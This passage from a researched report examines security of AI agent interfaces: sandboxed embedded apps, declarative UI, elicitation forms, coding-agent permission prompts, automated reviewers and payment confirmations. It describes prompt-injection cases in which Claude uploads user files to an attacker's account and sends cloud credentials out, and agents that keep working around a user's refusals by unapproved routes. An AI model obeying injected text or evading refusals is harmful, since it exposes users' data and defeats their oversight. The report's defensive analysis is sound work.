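| Isolation | A sandboxed iframe, and for hosts that are web pages, an intermediate frame with a different origin | Limits on processor time and memory |
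| Network access | Blocking every undeclared site | Warning the user about outside sites, keeping a list of blocked sites |
| Template | Fetching the page the server declared | Reviewing it before display |
| Tool calls from the page | Refusing tools that aren't open to the page | Asking the user to approve the call |
| Text added to the conversation | None | Asking the user first |
| Camera, microphone, location and clipboard | None | Granting access if the page requests it |
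| Appearance | None | Marking where the embedded page begins and ends |

Most of the required rules protect the host application from the page, while the rules that would help the user judge the page are mostly optional. A host could display a form without a border, forward all the form's permitted tool calls without asking the user, and still comply.

There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since asking about every click in a dashboard would cause approval fatigue, and a chess game needs fewer questions than a bank transfer. But it also means that someone who reads "MCP Apps support" on a product's feature list learns little about what its users get to see or approve.

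Hosts also have to add checks that the specification doesn't spell out. *MCP APPS*, the documentation for one host, describes a test that each declared site must pass before the host copies the site's name into the content security policy. Without this test, a server could hide extra policy rules inside a site's name. The same host opens only ordinary web links, because some other kinds of address can run a script.

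### Why one iframe may not be enough

A developer can turn a sandbox's restrictions on and off individually, and one combination of settings can defeat the sandbox altogether. Barthelet, whose company hosts tool servers, goes through the options in his talk.

The simplest way to display a tool server's interface is to put the server's HTML directly into an iframe without a sandbox. The embedded page then inherits the host's origin and content security policy. ChatGPT's policy allows only scripts that carry a one-time code from OpenAI's server, so the page's own scripts wouldn't run. If OpenAI relaxed the policy to allow them, those scripts could read ChatGPT's stored data.

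A sandbox can give the page an opaque origin, an identity that matches no site. This protects the host, but the page also loses access to its own cookies and stored data, because browsers organise them by origin. A booking form, for example, couldn't save a half-finished booking in the browser.

The developer can restore the page's real origin with the "allow-same-origin" setting, but here that origin is the host's. A page that can run scripts and shares its parent's origin can remove its own sandbox and reload without it. A2UI's integration guide warns of this for any iframe that allows both scripts and the same origin. Barthelet more precisely notes that the escape works only if the page and its parent share an origin.

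So the page needs an origin that belongs neither to the host nor to another app. It could load from its developer's own site, but ChatGPT would have to add every app developer's site to its policy. OpenAI could instead serve all the pages from a separate domain of its own, but it would have to run a service that delivers other people's code, which a smaller company might not afford.

The double-iframe pattern needs only a small loader on the separate domain. The host opens the loader in an outer iframe and sends it the server's HTML. The loader puts that HTML into an inner iframe, where the server's page shares the loader's origin and can use storage. Even if the page escaped the inner iframe, it would reach only the loader, and the browser would still block it from accessing the conversation.

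If every app used the same loader address, the apps could read one another's stored data. Barthelet recommends a separate subdomain for each app and extra care with cookies, which sites can share across subdomains. The specification requires apps to be separated from the host but not from one another. According to the specification, hosts typically use one origin per conversation unless a server requests its own, so two apps in the same conversation might share storage.

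A2UI's guide also uses two iframes, but its arrangement doesn't meet the MCP Apps rule for web hosts. The loader has the same origin as the host, and the inner page gets an opaque origin. This protects the host as long as nobody later adds the same-origin setting to the inner iframe, but it leaves the inner page without storage.

The guide also contradicts itself about pop-up windows. It includes them in the inner page's permissions, then describes leaving them out as a defence against data leaks through links. A developer who copies the permissions gets the less safe version. Its instructions for running one sample also switch off a test of the isolation. That is convenient during development, but a company could easily release a product with the test still off.

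### A2UI sends a description instead of a page

A host can avoid running third-party code by drawing the interface itself, as in A2UI, an open protocol from Google. Google's *Introducing A2UI* explains that code generated by a language model may be a significant security risk, so the agent sends a description in a data format that contains no code. The description lists components, such as a card, a text field and a button, and specifies how they fit together. A separate part contains the values they display.

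The host keeps a catalogue of components it has approved and displays only those. Since version 0.9, Google has encouraged developers to use the components their application already has. In an example on A2UI's website, an agent responds to a delayed flight by combining a flight card, a row of choices and a button into a rebooking screen. The user sees the application's own design, and the agent's description of the screen can work in both a browser and a phone app.

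The catalogue's safety depends on its components. If the image component loads any address it receives, the agent's description can leak data in the same way as an image in a Copilot answer. A2UI also has an optional component that embeds an MCP Apps page. A host that includes it runs outside code, so it needs the sandbox again.

### One booking form in both designs

Suppose a hotel runs a tool server, and a user asks an assistant for a room for two nights in March. With MCP Apps, the booking might go like this:

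1. The hotel's developers have written a form with a floor plan, and the server declares it as a template.
2. The model calls the hotel's availability tool. The host opens the form in its sandbox and passes it the dates and the free rooms.
3. The user clicks on a room near the garden. The form's script highlights the room and asks the host to call the hotel's price tool.
4. The user presses "Book". The form asks the host to call the booking tool, and the host either asks the user to confirm or forwards the call immediately.

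With A2UI, the hotel's developers don't write the form:

1. The host's developers have already built a date picker, a list of choices, a text field and a button.
2. The agent gets the free rooms from the hotel's server and describes a form that uses these components.
3. The host draws the form in its own style, and the user picks a room from the list.
4. The user presses "Book". The host sends the choice and the name of the button's action to the agent, which calls the booking tool.

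The hotel can express much more in its own page, where it can show the floor plan, update the price while the user drags the dates and include its own branding. The A2UI form can't show a floor plan unless the host has a component for one. This may not matter for a simple booking, but it would matter to a hotel that sells rooms by their view.

The hotel's page can also be misused in more ways. Its script can record what the user types before they press anything, and send it to the hotel. It can also change the text beside a button just before the user clicks. The host can read the messages the page sends but may have no record of what was on the screen when the user clicked. An A2UI description can't do these things by itself, because it contains no code. The host has every label and field before it draws them, so it could refuse a field labelled "password".

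A2UI has a different weakness because the agent composes the form during the conversation. Suppose a guest's review of the hotel contains a prompt injection, and the server returns the review along with the available rooms. The injection might lead the model to add a field for the user's email password, and the host would draw that field in its own familiar style. In the MCP Apps version, the hotel wrote the form before the review arrived, so the review could appear in the form as text but couldn't add a field unless the hotel's code mistakenly treated it as markup.

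A2UI therefore protects better against hostile code, while a fixed template protects better against a form that the agent makes up because of a prompt injection. A host could get both protections by keeping a few complete A2UI forms in its catalogue, such as a booking form whose fields the agent can't change. This would be the safest choice for common tasks, but the host's developers would have to prepare a form for each one.

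Neither design ensures that a button does what its label suggests. In either one, a button marked "See price" could start a booking, so the host has to check the resulting tool call rather than the label.

### Elicitation lets a server ask for information

A tool server sometimes needs input from the user partway through a task. A hotel's server, for example, might need an arrival time before it can finish a booking. MCP calls the server's request for this input "elicitation". The host application displays the question and sends back the user's answer, or reports that the user declined or closed the question.

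Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the current specification from July, has two modes. In form mode, the server sends a short message and a list of fields, and the host draws the form. The fields can hold only text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. The design is small and declarative, much like A2UI without the layouts.

In URL mode, the server sends a web address, and the user opens the page in a browser and enters the information there. Neither the host nor the model receives what the user types.

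The first version of the elicitation rules, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) project released in June 2025, didn't let servers request sensitive information through elicitation. The project added URL mode in November 2025, and servers must now use it instead of a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials. They may still use a form to ask for a name or an email address, because the user can review the request and decline it.

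The host must make clear which server is making the request and let the user decline or cancel. In form mode, it must also let the user check and change the answers before sending them. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting agents to the programs that display them, has adopted much the same rules, except that its host identifies the agent making the request.

Web addresses have stricter rules. The host must show the full address and must not open it until the user agrees. It must not fetch the page or any information about it beforehand, which rules out the link previews that leaked data in messaging apps. It should highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those with characters that resemble other letters. The host must open the page in a way that prevents both itself and the model from reading the page.

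The server must also keep personal information out of the address, and the address alone must not give access to anything protected. In the Copilot Cowork case, the download links alone did give such access.

The server must also use sign-in to check that the person who opens the address is the person who made the original request. Otherwise, an attacker could start a request to connect a calendar, then send the address to a colleague who uses the same server. The colleague would approve the connection, thinking it was for their own account, and the server would attach the colleague's calendar to the attacker's account. Showing the full address wouldn't prevent this, because it belongs to a genuine server.

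When the user agrees to open the address, the host tells the server only that the user agreed, not whether they finished. Until July, a server could send a separate message when the user was done. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project has removed that message, and the host now checks by repeating its original request.

The July version also limits when servers can ask questions. Earlier versions let a server send requests at any time, according to *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai. A server may now ask only while it is handling a request from the host. This prevents a compromised server from asking questions unprompted, though it can still add one to a task the user started.

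### A form that asks for too much

The specification bans servers from requesting passwords in a form, but a malicious server won't obey the ban, and the specification doesn't require the host to detect such a request. A host could reject fields with names like "password", but the server could get around this by asking for "the word you use to open your mail".

The hotel's form could ask for the user's email password, supposedly to find an old confirmation. The hotel would get the password even if all the technical protections worked, with the form running in a sandbox, contacting only declared sites and sending the answer through a tool call that the host logs.

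A2UI doesn't solve this either. A remote agent can still steal credentials with an ordinary text field if the user believes its misleading label. Google Cloud claims that because the host draws only approved components, a remote agent can't "steal credentials through a UI widget," but this is true only of theft by hidden code.

Salomon and colleagues list phishing as a threat. They acknowledge that an embedded page can still display misleading content, and recommend that the host mark the page's boundaries clearly. But other parts of the design make those boundaries less visible. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the host can apply its own colours, fonts and borders to the page so that the page matches the rest of the application. The page can ask to fill the whole window, and the server can ask for no border. The host may refuse these requests, but a developer who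 wants a tidy interface has little reason to refuse them.

Embedded forms also have weaker rules than elicitation forms. A host that displays an elicitation form must identify the server, and the server must not ask for a password. The MCP Apps specification has neither rule, even though an embedded page can be far more convincing than an elicitation form.

An embedded page can put users at risk even when the server that supplies it isn't malicious. Zavodchik and colleagues warn of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker stores a script through a server's tool and the script runs when another user opens the page. The sandbox would still protect the host application, but the script could display a false request for information and read whatever the page contains.

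Zavodchik and colleagues add that the script could send what it finds to the attacker's server. If the host enforces the content security policy, the script would also need, for example, a declared site that accepts data from anyone or a tool that stores text where the attacker can read it. The policy doesn't stop the script from running, because it permits any script written into the page, including the attacker's. To prevent that, the server's developer has to encode stored text before displaying it.

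This analysis of what could happen comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and it doesn't demonstrate the attack on a particular product. No independent audit of MCP Apps seems to have been published in 2026, and no catalogued flaw in the specification itself has been found. The extension is less than a year old, so this may only mean that few people have looked.

Hosts could still improve on the specification by showing the server's name and address above every embedded page, in a strip like the one for system alerts, and by preventing unfamiliar servers from filling the window. The name should come from the connection rather than the server's own description, which can contain any name. Showing the name would help only users who know which server they meant to use.

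Hosts could extend elicitation's rule on passwords and payment details to embedded pages, and tell users never to enter either inside a conversation. A server that needs these details would have to open a page in the browser, as in URL mode, where the usual protections against phishing apply. Users would then have to leave the conversation to sign in or pay, an interruption that developers embed pages to avoid.

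## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent may ask its user for dozens of decisions during a single task, compared with one or two for a booking form, because programming consists of many small actions that can each do damage. The agent edits files, installs packages, runs tests and uploads code, usually with all of the user's privileges on the machine.

Asking the user for approval before acting is the usual safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works. Sixteen let the user set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may touch, and 14 accept written rules. These figures show how common prompts are, but not whether they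 stop harmful actions.

### How a coding agent asks

The model acts by writing tool calls, such as requests to change a file or run a terminal command, which the host application must carry out. The application checks each call against its rules, which may allow it, refuse it or require approval. If the call needs approval, the agent pauses until the user reviews it and answers. The application runs the call if it is allowed or approved and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next one. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

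When Claude Code launched, it could read freely by default but asked before every file edit and shell command, except for a few harmless commands such as one that only prints text. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task under this default and walk away.

Other coding agents require permission for different actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards of six coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor. The first three rows of the table cover the agents' built-in file tools, and the last row covers the sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files a shell command can access.

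| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | GitHub Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in the project | Asks | Allows | Asks |
| Reading a file outside the project | Asks | Asks | Refuses |
| Editing a file outside the project | Asks | Refuses | Refuses |
| Sandbox for shell commands | Optional | On by default | Optional |

Codex can skip many permission prompts because its sandbox is on by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex may ask the user for permission to run it again outside, which is riskier because the sandbox no longer limits what the command can do.

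On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a model reviews each risky action in the user's place. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on at that point. Anyone can return to manual prompts, but many users now see far fewer of them.

### What "once", "for this session" and "always" grant

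A one-time approval covers only the action on the screen. A session approval covers similar actions until the session ends. An "always" approval saves a rule that also applies in later sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI both separate one-time approvals from longer ones. Anthropic's Claude Code likewise lets users approve an action once or allow it automatically from then on.

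Users can easily understand how long a permission lasts, but its scope is harder to judge. In an example that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex proposes a long command that uses "sed -i", a standard way to edit files in place, and offers to stop asking about "sed -i". That rule doesn't specify a file, so it could cover later edits to other files that the user would have wanted to see.

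Rules for programming languages are broader still. A user tired of approving Python scripts can allow every command that starts with "python", but a Python script can delete files, read passwords or contact a server. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for a language such as Python that allows nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

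A standing grant also helps an attacker, who can use a prompt injection to run a command the user has already allowed without triggering a permission prompt. Wang and colleagues add that these grants only accumulate, because the systems they examined have no principled way to reduce them. An application could make each grant expire after a few weeks unless the user renews it. Users would have to answer some prompts again, but grants they had forgotten would expire.

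Offering the narrowest useful permission first would also help. For the word replacement, that would be permission to edit this one file for the rest of the session. The user would get more prompts than with a rule allowing every "sed -i" command, but each approval would allow what the user probably thinks it allows.

### A high approval rate has several explanations

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to usage data reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *How we contain Claude across products*. The latter adds that the more prompts users see, the less attention they pay to each. By August 2026, the rate Anthropic reported had risen to 97%.

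This looks like approval fatigue, but the rate alone can't prove it. Suppose a programmer sees 100 prompts in a day and exactly one of the commands is harmful. Four kinds of reviewer might answer like this:

| Reviewer | Prompts refused | Approval rate | Chance of stopping the harmful command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every command and refuses only the harmful one | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Checks every command and also refuses six that are merely unwanted | 7 | 93% | 100% |
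| Reads nothing and refuses seven at random | 7 | 93% | 7% |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these prompts, while Claude Code's users approved 93%. Either careful review or random clicking could produce that 93% rate. When nearly all requests are harmless, the approval rate mostly measures how often the agent asks for something reasonable.

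The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have grown more careless, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, because some had moved to auto mode by then.

Figures from Anthropic are better evidence, though not proof, that users approve permission requests without considering them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't click "yes" to everything. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a sensible plan because they want a different design, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

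Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved their attention from the prompts to the work as a whole, so they may interrupt the agent only after it has done damage.

### Planting a dangerous command

Measuring attention directly requires showing people a harmful request and counting how many refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers who were recruited through a research company and knew the test as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

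The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized. If people who clicked quickly often saw the command late, some of the decline reflects differences between users.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. People probably refuse more often on a machine that holds their own files. And Anthropic published the result to support its new default. Even so, the result is far stronger evidence of inattention than a 93% approval rate. If ordinary users were three times as careful as these testers, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

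Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

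About 77% of respondents in that survey said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee complained that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeats the purpose of an agent meant to save time. These findings suggest that users would make better decisions about serious actions if those prompts weren't mixed in with hundreds of routine ones.

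This problem is oldest in web browsers, which warn users about unsafe connections. Many of these warnings are false alarms from badly configured but harmless sites. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of such warnings without reading them. They take the figure from earlier research, and it has the same limitation as Claude Code's approval rate, since a click doesn't show whether someone read the warning. Other browser research, reviewed by Salerno and colleagues, found that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times, and that a warning's design changes how they respond. Developers can therefore improve prompts somewhat by redesigning them, but that won't eliminate the effect of showing too many.

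### What went wrong in 290 reports

Laboratory tests don't show how prompts fail in daily use. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and 97 concerned Claude Code. In 158 reports, someone had suffered harm, such as a wiped drive or lost personal documents. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that nobody was known to have exploited.

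The researchers traced each report to one or more causes. The application's safeguards contributed to 218 reports, the model's mistakes to 168 and the user's review to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A few reports involved both problems.

No warning appeared for these 80 users at the decisive moment, because they had already switched the prompts off. If fatigue played a part, it was in that earlier decision. A study that only measures how carefully people read prompts would miss this group.

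The 31 uninformative prompts had a different fault. They didn't make clear what users were approving, so paying more attention might not have helped. One user approved a command to run a project's setup script, which looked routine, but the prompt didn't show the code inside the script. Long commands can be just as uninformative because few people can work out their effect at a glance. The choice of what to display instead matters most when money is involved, as with payment confirmations.

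The reports can't show how often prompts succeed, because users don't file a complaint when they refuse a bad command and carry on working. The exact counts are also less certain than the overall pattern, because an AI agent did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its work.

### Sandboxes remove questions

The most direct way to reduce prompts is to make more actions harmless. Claude Code's sandbox lets a command change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent can run commands within these limits without a prompt, and it asks the user only when a command needs to go beyond them.

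*Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic's employees know the product well, so other users may see a smaller reduction.

The remaining questions also become more meaningful. If the one harmful command in the example tries to send a password file to a stranger's server, the sandbox blocks it and the user gets a question about that server. That question is one of 16, and it concerns an unusual step. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold even if an injection changes what the model does.

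The sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files outside the project.

However, sandboxes interfere with real work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. When an application keeps offering to run failed commands without the sandbox, users may eventually turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent can still delete the project's files.

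Data can also leak through a server that the agent is allowed to contact. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which needed access to Anthropic's servers. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter checked only the address, which was approved, so it let the upload through, much as Microsoft's policy let image requests through to Teams and Bing. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

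Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that deals with damage inside the boundary. It puts the agent's changes in a holding area and leaves the real files untouched until the user accepts the changes at the end. The user reviews the actual effects, such as a deleted file, instead of guessing them from a command. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. But a holding area can't take back a secret that has already left the machine, so YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files. The list of changes could also grow so long that users don't read it.

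### Rules that users write themselves

A user can answer some permission questions in advance by writing rules, such as one that lets the agent read anything in one folder and another that forbids it to access a different folder. The application can check these rules instantly and apply them the same way every time.

A permission rule works only if code outside the model enforces it. Many people write their rules in an instruction file that the model reads. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model didn't follow an instruction. In 28 of them, the application had dropped the instruction from the model's context when it shortened a long session. Rules that match the text of a command also have gaps. If a rule blocks the usual delete command, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python.

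People may also avoid making the decision a rule requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

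One group approved every action individually. In the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the user. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action | Model review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
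| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people with their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It was also about 15 points lower than that of the group with model review, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

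The rules themselves did little harm, because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got prompts during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

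It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules, because Yan didn't collect their reasons and the three designs differ in several ways. They may have felt that they had already dealt with safety. Yan also put some later participants in the group with rules without assigning them at random, which complicates the comparison, but the result was similar among those who were randomly assigned.

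Some of the "unrequested" actions were harmless. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. The blocking rates therefore partly measure whether participants agreed with the researcher about what the assistant should do. But only about a third of the group asked to approve every action let the assistant read private messages, which shows that people can tell requests apart when there are few of them and they are plainly worded.

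None of the requested tasks needed private data, so these participants could have chosen "Never" for it without losing anything. Only ten of the 35 did. They couldn't know this in advance, which is the main difficulty with written rules. Programmers with a settled way of working can predict their needs better, so rules may suit them better. An application could also show how a rule would have handled last week's actions before the user saves it.

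### Approving a plan

A coding agent can describe its plan and ask for one approval before it changes anything. The user then judges a goal and a method instead of twenty separate commands, and can correct a wrong approach before the work begins, when that is easiest. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they take this decision seriously.

But the model writes the plan, and the plan doesn't limit what the model does afterwards. A prompt injection in a file the agent reads later can change what the agent does without changing the approved text. Even without an attacker, agents can stray from the task. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study asked an agent to change one project in a shared workspace and found that it had also changed others.

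The application can make a plan more binding by turning parts of it into limits. If the plan is to edit two folders and download one package, the application can permit only those actions and ask again about anything else. The user would still get one main question, and code would check the agent's actions against the limits. This takes more work to build, and the agent has to stop if it finds halfway through that it needs a third folder. Dividing the plan into stages may work better for long tasks. In a study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

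### Automated review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no review. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the reviewing model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again more carefully. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer approach.

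The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. These are left out so that an injection in a file can't reach the reviewer directly and the agent's explanations can't influence it to approve something. The reviewer judges the action itself, much as a trusted display shows the action rather than the agent's account of it.

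In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Auto mode's performance didn't decline over a long session.

The reviewer did worse on harder cases. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not mean that it should overwrite the shared history. The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

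Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

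Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average even without review. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time when Codex ran without restrictions and 5.8% of the time with Codex's own automated review. Automated review therefore prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

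Automated review can miss a harmful instruction when it comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a malicious request into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside server. A reviewer that checks whether the user wanted an action would find that the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access reliably stop such an attack.

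Automated reviewers can also be hard for users to understand. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents, including Codex, in May and June 2026 and reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. They found that the commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes, either asking users frequent questions or using an automated reviewer that gave users little insight or control. Users can't easily correct a reviewer if they don't know why it allowed something.

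### The case for keeping some prompts

Wang and colleagues argue that users have to stay involved because only they know what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves much unspecified, and no model can recover a preference the user never expressed. They also warn that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead a model that guards it. In support, they note that none of their 21 systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

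That last point is now out of date. Claude Code's auto mode does roughly this, and it was a limited preview in March 2026 and became a default in August. The argument about missing information still holds, and the 17% of misses in Anthropic's test were mostly errors of this kind.

Anthropic doesn't recommend abandoning prompts altogether. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The comparison with the 1,053 testers shows that automated review beats a distracted person, but not necessarily an attentive one.

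A prompt seems worthwhile when the action is rare, hard to undo and within the user's ability to judge, such as deleting a database used by customers. Running the project's tests for the thirtieth time doesn't meet these criteria, nor does a command the user can't read. Anthropic takes users' ability to judge commands into account in its own products. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a shell command, but an office worker using Claude Cowork shouldn't have to judge whether a cryptic line deletes the right files, so Anthropic chose fixed limits over technical questions for these users.

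If an application keeps permission prompts only for a list of dangerous actions, any action missing from the list runs without a prompt. The developer can't foresee every dangerous action, so the risk is acceptable only if a sandbox or an automated reviewer handles the actions that no longer produce a prompt.

### Limits on the requests themselves

An attacker can exploit fatigue by making the agent ask again and again. Attackers have used a similar tactic against multi-factor authentication, in which a service asks for proof of identity in addition to a password, often a tap on "Approve" in a phone app. Someone who has stolen a password can keep trying to sign in, and each attempt sends the owner another request. In September 2022, Uber reported that an attacker had done this to one of its contractors until the contractor accepted a request.

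Services responded by limiting how many requests they send and by requiring more than a tap to approve one. In one common design, the sign-in page displays a number that the user has to type into the app. The account owner can't absent-mindedly approve an attacker's attempt, because they don't have the number. This step adds a few seconds to sign-in for legitimate users.

A coding agent's user has a harder time spotting a harmful request than the contractor did. A sign-in request is suspicious when nobody is signing in, but someone who has just started a coding task expects requests, so a harmful one doesn't stand out by its timing. The application can still limit how it asks, and should do so in code that the model can't influence.

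Merging duplicate prompts is the mildest limit because the user loses almost nothing. If the agent runs the same tests after every edit, the application can show one prompt that states how many times the permission applies. The application must merge commands only if they match exactly, including the folder they run in and any invisible characters that terminal filtering would reveal. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a different command among familiar ones.

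A cap on permission requests is stricter. After, say, ten requests in one task, the application stops the agent and shows the user what the agent has done and what it would do next. The user can then reconsider the whole task instead of quickly approving an eleventh request. The application must never approve the remaining requests automatically once the cap is reached. Some large tasks will reach the cap for innocent reasons, and an attacker could use up the requests to halt the work, but a halted task does less damage than a careless approval.

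Making an agent pause after refusals addresses its tendency to keep trying. An agent normally responds to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task, which is useful when a harmless alternative exists but can also lead it to do what the user refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working, apparently by a route that needed no approval. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which agents could use shell commands to get around restrictions on the built-in file tools.

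Claude Code already has a limit of this kind in auto mode. After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the application stops the model and asks the user how to proceed. If it is running without a user, the process ends. An application could apply a similar rule to the user's own refusals. After the user refuses the same kind of action twice, the agent would have to wait for the user to write a new instruction.

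The user should also be able to say what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, such as any method that requires a certain password. If the prompt has only a "No" button, the application can't tell which the user means. A second button for the wider refusal would make the prompt slightly more complicated. The application could fully enforce that refusal only where it can block the resource itself, for example by removing the password file from the sandbox.

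## Payment confirmations that show and fix the exact action

A permission prompt for a shell command often doesn't make clear what the command will do. A payment is easier to describe, because the user mainly needs to know how much money goes to whom. European banks already have to ensure that the payment a customer approves is the one that goes through, and the methods they use also work for agents.

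### The European rule on amount and payee

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules for strong customer authentication. A customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

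For remote payments, the code also has to meet a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so any change to either invalidates it. The bank also has to protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process, because otherwise the payer could see one payment while approving another.

A dynamically linked code works for only one amount and one payee. An ordinary one-time code shows only that the right person was probably there, so someone who got hold of it could use it for a different payment.

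The regulation lets banks use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The EBA, the EU's banking authority, adds that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

Dynamic linking makes payments less flexible. If a shop adds three euros for shipping after the customer has approved the total, the customer has to approve again. The rule is looser for a batch of payments. The code must be specific to the total and the payees but not to each payee's share, so an agent that pays several invoices at once should show and fix every amount.

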